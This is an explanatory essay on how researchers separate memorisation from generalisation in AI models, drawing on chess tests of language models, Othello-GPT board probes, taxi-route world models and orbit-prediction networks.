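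Researchers had long suspected that Defects4J and CVEFixes were contaminated, because both consist of well-known faults in public software. Their low sensitivity could mean that the models have learned general patterns of faults. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead have seen so many slightly different copies of these programs that they recognise them even after small changes. In that case, low sensitivity would be a sign of very thorough memorisation. A model that gave the same answer whatever the code would also have a sensitivity of zero.

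High sensitivity is also ambiguous. The researchers point out that a model may fail on the changed version because it never learned enough about that kind of problem. Chance can also raise the measure, because it is the largest of several falls in score, and each score is an average of only three answers. The table therefore doesn't reliably rank the models by how much they have memorised. It is better evidence that a model's robustness on one programming task is a poor guide to its robustness on another.

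### Problems with no stored answer

All these checks are meant to estimate how much memory contributes to a score. If nobody has published the answer, there is nothing to recall, so m is zero and the score measures s directly.

Suppose physicists gave a model calculations from their own unpublished research, each with a definite answer. If the model got most of them right, it could not have done so by recalling the answers.

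The evidence against recall would be even stronger if the model gave correct answers where the physicists' own solutions contained errors, because a model that had memorised leaked solutions would repeat those errors.

A proof of an open conjecture is stronger evidence against memorisation, because no person had found the solution either. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 square grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs. A finer grid can have more. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are separated by five steps along a row or column, or by three steps in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point well inside a large grid then has 12 others at distance one, instead of four. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could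 do much better than the best grids. More precisely, for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, the number of pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, suitable arrangements exceed n raised to that exponent, however large n becomes. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as the news site The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The model could not have read a disproof beforehand, though it could have read a great deal about the conjecture.

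A result like this rules out recall of the solution, but the solver may still have reused known methods. A physics calculation can be new in its details and follow a standard technique, and a new proof may combine steps that mathematicians have used elsewhere. Human experts also reuse methods, so doing this is no sign that a solver lacks understanding. But the solver may have relied on many heuristics that happened to be sufficient, instead of a structural model.

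The disproof is also weak evidence of reliability, because it is a single success and we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many other open problems the model attempted. Testing the model on a set of unpublished calculations would give a success rate, but only for well-defined problems with checkable answers. Neither kind of evidence shows how the same model would do in another subject, or on an easy question that closely resembles a famous one.

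## Chess positions from familiar to impossible

A problem that nobody has solved before rules out a stored answer, but chess can also be used to measure how a model's performance changes as problems become less familiar. Every game starts from the same position, and books, websites and databases cover the first few moves in great detail. There are about 10⁴³ possible positions, though, so most games soon reach one that is in no database. The rules are the same in every position, and chess programs called engines, which play far better than any person, can grade every move.

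Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used chess to test language models without knowing what was in their training text. To see how quickly games reach unfamiliar positions, they simulated 50 games, choosing each move from an engine's top three, and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. The database contained most of the early positions, but the share it contained fell quickly and was lowest around move 30.

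### Three classes of position

They built three sets of 500 positions:

- Opening positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in the database, so the models had probably trained on many discussions of them.
- Random-move positions came from ten random legal moves by each side. None was in the database, but they kept some features of ordinary openings.
- Scattered positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many of them could hardly arise in a real game, or could not arise at all.

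An engine values a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If a player is 3 pawns ahead before a move and 1 pawn ahead after it, the move has lost 200 centipawns. A move that loses fewer than 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a serious blunder. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves that maximum.

The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in September and October 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. All the models ran with the least reasoning their settings allowed, and GPT-5 also ran with moderate reasoning. The GPT figures below are for moves written as two squares, such as "e2e4", and the Gemini and Claude figures are for standard chess notation.

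| Model | Illegal, opening (%) | Illegal, random-move (%) | Illegal, scattered (%) | Loss, opening | Loss, random-move | Loss, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 9 | 70 | 287 |
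| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Every model lost more as positions became less familiar. Much of the loss on scattered positions comes from the penalty for illegal moves. When Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did about four times better than random choice in opening positions, but no better than random in scattered ones.

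### Illegal moves as a test of rule knowledge

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence than the weak ones. Weak moves might only show that good moves are harder for anyone to find in a strange position. Checking whether a move is legal takes no judgement, because the rules are the same in every position. Someone who knows them might need more time in an unfamiliar position but shouldn't make more illegal moves. In a human experiment they cite, an unfamiliar notation slowed players down, but their error rate stayed below 1%. That experiment changed the notation but not the kind of position, and nobody has tested people on these 1,500 positions.

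Legality also matters because the opening scores are hard to interpret. Pleiss and colleagues define memorisation as performing well on familiar positions and generalisation as performing well on unfamiliar ones, so a model that worked out a good opening move from scratch would count as memorising.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested several models on a position that breaks the rules of chess, with a white pawn on White's first row, which no white pawn can ever occupy. DeepSeek Chat gave White a 100% chance of winning, and GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also returned evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position because of the pawn. Evaluating the position is weaker evidence that a model doesn't understand the rules than playing an illegal move, since the engine Stockfish, which never plays illegal moves, also evaluated it.

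### The generalisation ratio

To compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar positions, Pleiss and colleagues divide one average loss by the other:

ratio = (average loss on scattered positions) / (average loss on opening positions).

A ratio of 1 between the losses on scattered and opening positions would mean that a model played equally well on both. In the main analysis, which uses standard chess notation, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost 298.81 centipawns per move on scattered positions and 11.72 on opening positions, a ratio of about 25. With minimal reasoning, the losses were about 846 and 51, and the ratio was about 16.

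Reasoning reduced the loss per move by about 547 centipawns on scattered positions and by only 40 on opening positions. The ratio of scattered loss to opening loss still rose, because the opening loss fell by 77% and the scattered loss by 65%. Pleiss and colleagues take the higher ratio as a sign that a chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation.

The paper's own figures give reasons to doubt this. The largest percentage improvement, 85%, was on random-move positions, none of which were in the database. The ratio is also unstable when the opening loss is small. With moves written as two squares, it is about 31 for the same model and the same positions. If only legal moves count, it is about 20 with either minimal or moderate reasoning, although the two averages then cover different positions.

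Pleiss and colleagues also calculate improvement per 1,000 tokens of reasoning, which was 22.5% on opening positions and 3.8% on scattered ones. GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a typical opening position and 17,000 on a scattered one. Since no improvement can exceed 100%, even perfect play on the scattered positions would have scored only about 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. The measure therefore penalises a model for thinking longer about harder problems.

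Another claim is that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. The loss on scattered positions fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, however, GPT-5's loss was about 66% lower than GPT-4o's.

### Kings in check and answers cut short

The scattered positions were probably harder as well as less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself, with two seconds per position. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 3.91 in its best class to 53.73 in its worst, a ratio of about 14. Scattered positions were probably rare in Leela's training too, so this ratio doesn't measure difficulty alone. Still, an engine can follow the rules perfectly and have a ratio far above 1.

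Legality can also be harder to judge in some positions. A player whose king is under attack (in check) must deal with the attack at once, which makes most moves illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the scattered positions and 0.4% of the opening positions. In one scattered position, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning ignored a check and captured a piece elsewhere. With moderate reasoning, it played a legal move, but the move lost 992 centipawns.

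With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions where it was in check and in only 0.9% of the others. It could evidently move the pieces correctly on boards unlike any in ordinary play, and nearly all its illegal moves came from failing to deal with a check. Models that reasoned less also made illegal moves when they were not in check. Without a check, GPT-4o moved illegally in 32.7% of random-move positions and 51.7% of scattered ones.

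The models may also have misread the board. They received each position as a line of text, where "r3k2r" means a rook, three empty squares, a king, two empty squares and another rook. Common openings may split into familiar tokens, while scattered positions break into unusual fragments. Pleiss and colleagues reply that a system with a robust ability to generalise should be able to read the line symbol by symbol. That is a fair demand, but a model that fails it may still know the rules, and many people would also make mistakes playing from such a line without a board. The results were similar for both ways of writing the answer, but Pleiss and colleagues did not try other ways of presenting the position. They also did not look inside the models for a representation of the board, as researchers have done with networks trained on the game Othello.

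Claude's answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and 201 of them reached the limit, all but one on scattered positions. All 201 began with written reasoning, although the instructions asked for only a move and a short explanation in a fixed format. Pleiss and colleagues counted a cut-off answer as illegal if it contained no legal move. Without the cut-off answers, Claude's rate of illegal answers on scattered positions falls from 72.0% to 54.3%. That is still high, and it may be an underestimate, because the positions on which Claude tried to reason may have been the hardest ones.

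### A network trained only on chess

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 528 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. To control what the model was trained on, they removed two kinds of position before training: those with more pieces of one type than a chess set contains, such as three white queens, and those where a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both kinds of position can occur in real games when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

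The training did not state any rules, and nothing prevented the network from choosing an illegal move. These are some of its results, in percent:

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100.0 | 56.3 |
| More pieces of a type than a set contains | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Starting positions in random order | 97.0 | 22.8 |
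| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network's ability to make legal moves carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to find good ones. Agreement with Stockfish exaggerates the decline for starting positions, where several moves are usually good. But on the boards full of knights and rooks, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time, so it was making legal moves with little ability to pick good ones.

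The high rate of legal moves is not directly comparable with the language models' results. On the boards of knights and rooks, Black has only a king, so White never has to answer a check. The network did have some trouble with king safety, as its only illegal moves on puzzles with unusual sets of pieces were four attempts to move a piece that was shielding its own king. It handled hundreds of other positions with such pieces correctly. The study therefore shows that a transformer can learn rules that hold far outside its training data, at least when it trains on hundreds of millions of chess positions.

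Mészáros and colleagues also tried the network in full games. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, the network did worse against weakened versions of Stockfish than in ordinary chess. On the website Lichess, its ratings in the two games were nearly the same, at 1571 and 1550. The researchers suggest that its Lichess opponents also rely on memorised openings, which don't help when the pieces are shuffled.

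### What chess masters remember

Psychologists have studied how much human chess skill depends on familiar patterns. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, asked three players, from novice to master, to reproduce positions on a second board. In one task the original stayed in view, and in the other the players saw it for only five seconds. Chase and Simon used glances and pauses to work out which pieces the players remembered as a group.

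Chase and Simon were building on experiments by Adriaan de Groot. As Matuschak recounts in *Chase and Simon*, masters could reliably reconstruct a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, but not a random arrangement of pieces. The proposed explanation is that masters have an ordinary short-term memory but fit more into it by remembering familiar groups of pieces as single chunks. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage on random positions too.

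Human experts also depend on stored patterns, so a model that plays worse on scattered positions may still understand chess. But the experiments on human experts tested memory, while a language model has the position in its input throughout. A master who can't rebuild a random board from memory can still see which moves are legal when looking at it, but in March 2026 Gemini and Claude, with little reasoning, failed to find a legal move in more than half of the scattered positions.

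### Chess results from late 2026

Models have since become much better at playing full games. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that many leading models of that year struggled to finish games or to win consistently against an opponent that moved at random. On 15 November 2026, the online leaderboard chessbenchllm listed these ratings, on a scale where a program that moves at random has 400:

| Model | Reasoning | Rating | Games | Legal at first attempt (%) |
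|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 201 | 214 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5 | medium | 1085 | 22 | 100.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 1867 | 11 | 98.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 1996 | 61 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 2243 | 13 | 99.8 |

Some of these ratings rest on few games, and Gemini 4 Carbon's could plausibly be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. The models also get more help than Pleiss and colleagues gave theirs, including a drawing of the board and the list of moves so far. Full games start from the usual position, so the ratings don't show how the newer models would do on scattered positions.

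Testing only one version of a model can be misleading, as two older models on the same leaderboard show. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version that Pleiss and colleagues tested, made a legal move at the first attempt only 47.8% of the time and had a rating of −500. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a closely related 2023 model that does no extended reasoning, did so 99.6% of the time and had a rating of 1643.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 new positions that resemble the random-move class more closely. Each comes from a game that began with six random moves per side, after which an engine of limited strength played on. The model has to find the single best move. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. The best two of five human players each scored 75% on a sample of 20 puzzles.

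By October 2026, models did well on positions from human games. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested models on 1,000 such positions and counted a move as a mistake if it cut the expected chance of winning by at least 10%. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a mistake in 86.8% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 89.0%. The paper estimated Sol's rating at 2071, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster on Lichess. The November leaderboard rated Sol only 1587 at the same reasoning level, so ratings from different set-ups can't be compared directly.

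Bhaskar and colleagues also built Queen, a small language model connected to a chess network, which reached a rating of 2697. Queen played far better than Sol but explained chess ideas less well, scoring 2.76 out of 5 for its use of concepts against Sol's 3.61. Sol did the scoring, which may have biased the results towards its own style, but Queen's explanations did contain invented tactical patterns.

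## Othello boards, city maps and planetary orbits

A language model that plays illegal chess moves may have no accurate representation of the board, or it may have one and use it badly, and the moves alone don't show which. Researchers have looked for an internal board in a network trained only on Othello, and have asked similar questions about networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits. All these networks predict the next item in a sequence very well. The researchers wanted to know whether the networks do so using a world model, meaning a structural model of whatever produced the sequence.

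### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. An arbitrary symbol stood for each square, so nothing in the data showed that there was a board, which squares were neighbours, or that discs changed colour. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For a second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, the figure was 5.17%.

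"Emergent World Representations" tested whether its Othello network had memorised games by removing from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen. It can't have memorised those games, although some of the same boards can arise from other openings.

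### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. A more flexible probe misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, the flexible probe misclassified about 25%, so its low error depended on information about the board that training had added, and not just on the probe's own computation.

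This doesn't show that the network uses the information, which could be a by-product of processing the moves. To find out, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its calculation. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

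These interventions are much better evidence of a structural model than the probes are. The probe had learned only where the discs were, so it could not have supplied the legal moves. The network also can't have memorised what to do on boards that never occur.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe can read the board. Their probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly when discs were labelled "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent). A linear probe for black and white reached only about 75%. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't make that switch because it only computes a weighted sum. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because the researcher may have looked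 for it in the wrong form.

Using this description of the board, researchers could change a disc's colour in the network's representation by adding a fixed list of numbers to the network's activity. Its predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position.

### A board built from local rules

The internal board does not account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, in the second half of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right before the layer where the full internal board was correct. As the real board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both methods.

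OthelloGPT can't work out the board as a person would, by replaying the game, because that could take 60 steps in a row and the network has only eight layers. Instead, it seems to apply many local rules at once. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron that responds when someone has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The neuron then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is often right because a new disc often captures its neighbours, but the rule ignores the discs' colours, so other parts of the network have to correct it when there was no capture.

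Singh and colleagues tried to describe all 2,048 neurons in one layer with short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of them, the questions explained more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. They then switched off neurons that seemed to detect a particular line of discs that makes a move legal. The model's probability for that move fell by 0.057 on average when that line was present, and by 0.031 when a different line made the same move legal. The neurons therefore help the model apply the rule that the questions describe, but the small difference shows that much else in the model contributes too.

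Othello-GPT can have a structural model even though each of these rules is a heuristic. An electronic circuit that adds numbers also consists of simple operations, none of which is addition. The local rules together calculate something that none of them calculates alone, like the groups of neurons that Llama uses to add. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) takes an intermediate position, that an approximate match between a network's internal state and the real one is evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, while heuristics may explain the rest. Freeborn similarly describes the understanding in such systems as real but fractured.

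### Two tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a program keeps track of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with an imagined version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

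The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, suggests a better test. It implies that if two states of such a game really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. Suppose each column holds six discs, and the first column contains two discs on board A and three on board B. Both boards have room for three more discs in that column, but only A has room for a fourth, so a test that looks one move ahead would miss the difference.

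Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from this:

- Compression: two sequences lead to the same state, so the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- Distinction: two sequences lead to different states, so the network should accept continuations after one that it rejects after the other, and these should be the right ones.

They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each move in it a probability above 1%.

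They tried the tests on transformers trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The underlying map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the networks saw only the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "northeast". One network trained on the shortest routes between pairs of places. Another trained on routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city. These are their scores, in percent:

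| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read by probe | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The last column shows how many of the continuations that separate the two states the network handled correctly.

The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time, so its low scores are surprising. The distinction score is a partly unfair test of its map, because a network trained on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, even if its map is perfect. The low compression score is harder to explain this way, because both routes had reached the same intersection and had the same destination.

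### Impossible streets and detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 pairs of places, then used a program that followed real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips in writing out directions.

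They then forced the networks to take detours. At each turn, there was a fixed chance that a random legal turn would replace the network's choice. The table shows the percentage of rides that remained valid:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

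The shortest routes averaged around 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of rides would include at least one. About a third of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the network fail.

The random-walk network coped far better with detours, although its success rate at the 75% detour rate fell to 51% when the researchers chose the turn it rated least likely. The Othello networks showed the same contrast. The one trained on random games did well on both the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed immediately after forced moves. Expert games and efficient routes leave out most of what the rules allow, which may be why the networks trained on them learned less about the rules.

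### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and concluded that it does have an accurate map. They found a pattern of activity for each intersection. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's position with the one for an intersection next to the destination, the network output the turn that leads from that intersection to the destination. This worked in at least one situation for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

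To test whether the network represents streets, the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the network a turn to make, and recorded which other intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network also represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this "goal compass", the turns remained legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant places.

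According to Beckmann and colleagues, the impossible streets appear because the network loses track of the taxi's position on this map. More than 4,500 patterns share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap. On a long, unfamiliar ride, the signal for the true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then produce a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the taxi's real position. The rides used to draw the map were unfamiliar in this way, as their destinations were typically 32 moves from the start, compared with nine in training.

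They tested this explanation by removing the interfering activity at moments when the wrong pattern had become the strongest and led to an illegal turn. This cut the probability that the network gave to illegal turns by 80%.

The compression test also seems to have measured something other than its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network had located both routes at the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. When the researchers moved the destination further away and lengthened the continuations, leaving the original routes unchanged, the compression score fell from 98% to 17%.

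This reply is persuasive for the random-walk network, because it rests on interventions and explains the earlier failures. But that network had already done best on the original tests, and the reply doesn't show that the shortest-route network, which usually failed after a single detour, has a similar map. Even in the random-walk network, almost a quarter of the streets failed the stricter version of the street test.

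Other results suggest that a network's design affects how well it learns the city. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers greatly improved performance, while widening them hardly helped. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes networks trained on the shortest routes to predict several turns ahead instead of one. This training improved both compression and resistance to detours, though the paper tested only a 1% chance of a detour.

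### Orbits and the inductive-bias probe

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

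Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems. The researchers then tested it with a method they call an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when a few examples fit many patterns. If the network has a Newtonian model, then after training on a small amount of new data it should favour patterns based on the quantities in Newton's theory.

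The method has five steps:

1. Choose the quantities that define a state. For orbits, these are the planets' masses and their relative positions and velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state, using a different formula for each dataset.
3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs, and measure how similar their answers are for each pair of inputs.
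5. Compare these similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

The probes used on Othello-GPT, by contrast, read information from a network without changing it. A network that extrapolates from the state should produce similar outputs for similar states, as the oracle does. The orbit network often produced similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

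Vafa and colleagues also trained the network further to predict the force of gravity on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions, and repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and another was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't even depend on the distance. When they applied the same procedure to the oracle's predictions, it found the correct law all five times.

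They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The five formulas do show that the network had not learned to predict force from Newton's law, but they don't show that it contained five laws of its own. All five samples came from the same further-trained network and the same test set, and a search for formulas will return one even if the predictions follow no simple law.

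### Kepler's model or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. A linear probe on the trained network recovered the coordinates only roughly, explaining 86% of their variation, and a network needs accurate positions to calculate the distances in Newton's law.

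Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise so that the networks learned to recover from their own small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe could explain about 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's size and shape, but only about 90% of the variation in forces. With two positions, it could explain 99.9% for forces and about 90% for the ellipse.

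The physics explains why two positions favour forces. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

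A network can therefore have an accurate structural model of an orbit and still fail a test for Newton's laws. Kepler's ellipses are a real regularity, and they are enough for the task the network was trained on. But they don't describe forces in other situations, so the Newtonian test measures something that good orbit predictions don't require.

The new experiments are also simpler than the original. Every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues probed the network's activity but did not alter it, so they showed that the forces were present in the activity but not that the network's predictions depended on them. They also point out that a probe can find only what a researcher knows to look for.

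### What further training measures

The inductive-bias probe changes the network it is testing, so a poor result may reflect the further training more than what the network had already learned. The Othello results give some reason to worry about this. In the Othello version, Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network further on 100 examples. They then checked whether the network gave the same label to different move orders leading to the same board, and different labels to different boards. In a separate task, the network had to learn which colour had more discs.

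| Transformer | Same board treated alike | Different boards told apart | Accuracy on which colour has more discs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4 |
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6 |

In the first two columns, 0 means no better than an uninformative network and 1 means perfect. By these measures, training on Othello made the network no better at recognising the same board and worse at telling boards apart, but it made the network much better at learning a real fact about the board. A network that represents similar boards in similar ways tends to give them the same label, which lowers its score when the labels are random but helps when the labels are facts about the discs.

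In defence of the method, Vafa and colleagues report that, across several kinds of network, a combination of the two scores correlated with performance on three real questions about the board, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. They also found that the networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Beckmann and colleagues found something similar in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. These networks had trained only to predict the next move, and such boards or intersections are interchangeable for that purpose.

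### Systems that control machines

Some AI systems include a component designed to predict the result of each action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three such systems on simple simulated tasks, including swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. They compared the internal state each system predicted several steps ahead with the state it formed when it reached that step. Systems could do well on a task even when these predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps.

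One of the systems, TD-MPC2, also has components that learn directly which actions lead to high scores. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed these and made it plan with its predictions alone, versions that had learned from images scored much lower on the pendulum and cart tasks, because the removed components had been making up for a poor model. Versions with accurate internal predictions did as well as before.

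They also show how a probe can miss this kind of failure. They added noise to a perfect cart simulator's predictions of how the cart would move. Probes could still read the cart's current state perfectly, but performance on the task got worse. A structural model has to represent both the current state and how it changes, and reading a board or a location from a network tests only whether it represents the current state.

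### Small networks and large language models

Most of these networks are small and trained on a single subject, so they may not be representative of large language models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small design, but these models, like the earlier ones, were trained specifically on Othello moves.

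There is less evidence about models that have had no such training. Vafa and colleagues (2024) gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fully determined the seating. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which statements could come next, and it scored only 21% on compression. Without access to GPT-4's internal activity, the researchers could not check whether it had represented the arrangements correctly and made its mistakes later, as the taxi network did.

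Their 2025 study included a small test of three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor. However, the instructions called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so a model that could apply Newton's law could still fail because it didn't recognise what the numbers were.

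## What the tests have in common and where they mislead

Most of the tests in these cases compare a system's performance on items where memory would help with its performance on items where it wouldn't. The tester then attributes a difference to memorisation. This is only safe if the two sets of items are alike in every other way, which is hard to arrange. If they aren't, the test can produce a false alarm, where it indicates memorisation although the system used a rule or a heuristic, or a miss, where it fails to show that the system relied on memory.

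| Test | What the tester varies | Result read as memorisation | Access needed | Main false alarm | Main miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed questions: altered items | A detail that changes the answer | The score falls, or the old answer comes back | Answers only | The change makes the item harder | The model notices the change and solves the item |
| Changed questions: rewording | The wording, with the same answer | The score falls | Answers only | The new wording is clumsy | The remembered answer still fits |
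| Fresh questions | The whole set of questions | The new set gets a lower score | Answers only | The new set is harder | The model could have solved the remembered questions anyway |
| Frequency effects | How common an item is in the training text | Common items get higher scores | Answers and word counts | Common items are easier to learn or retrieve | Stored items are all equally common |
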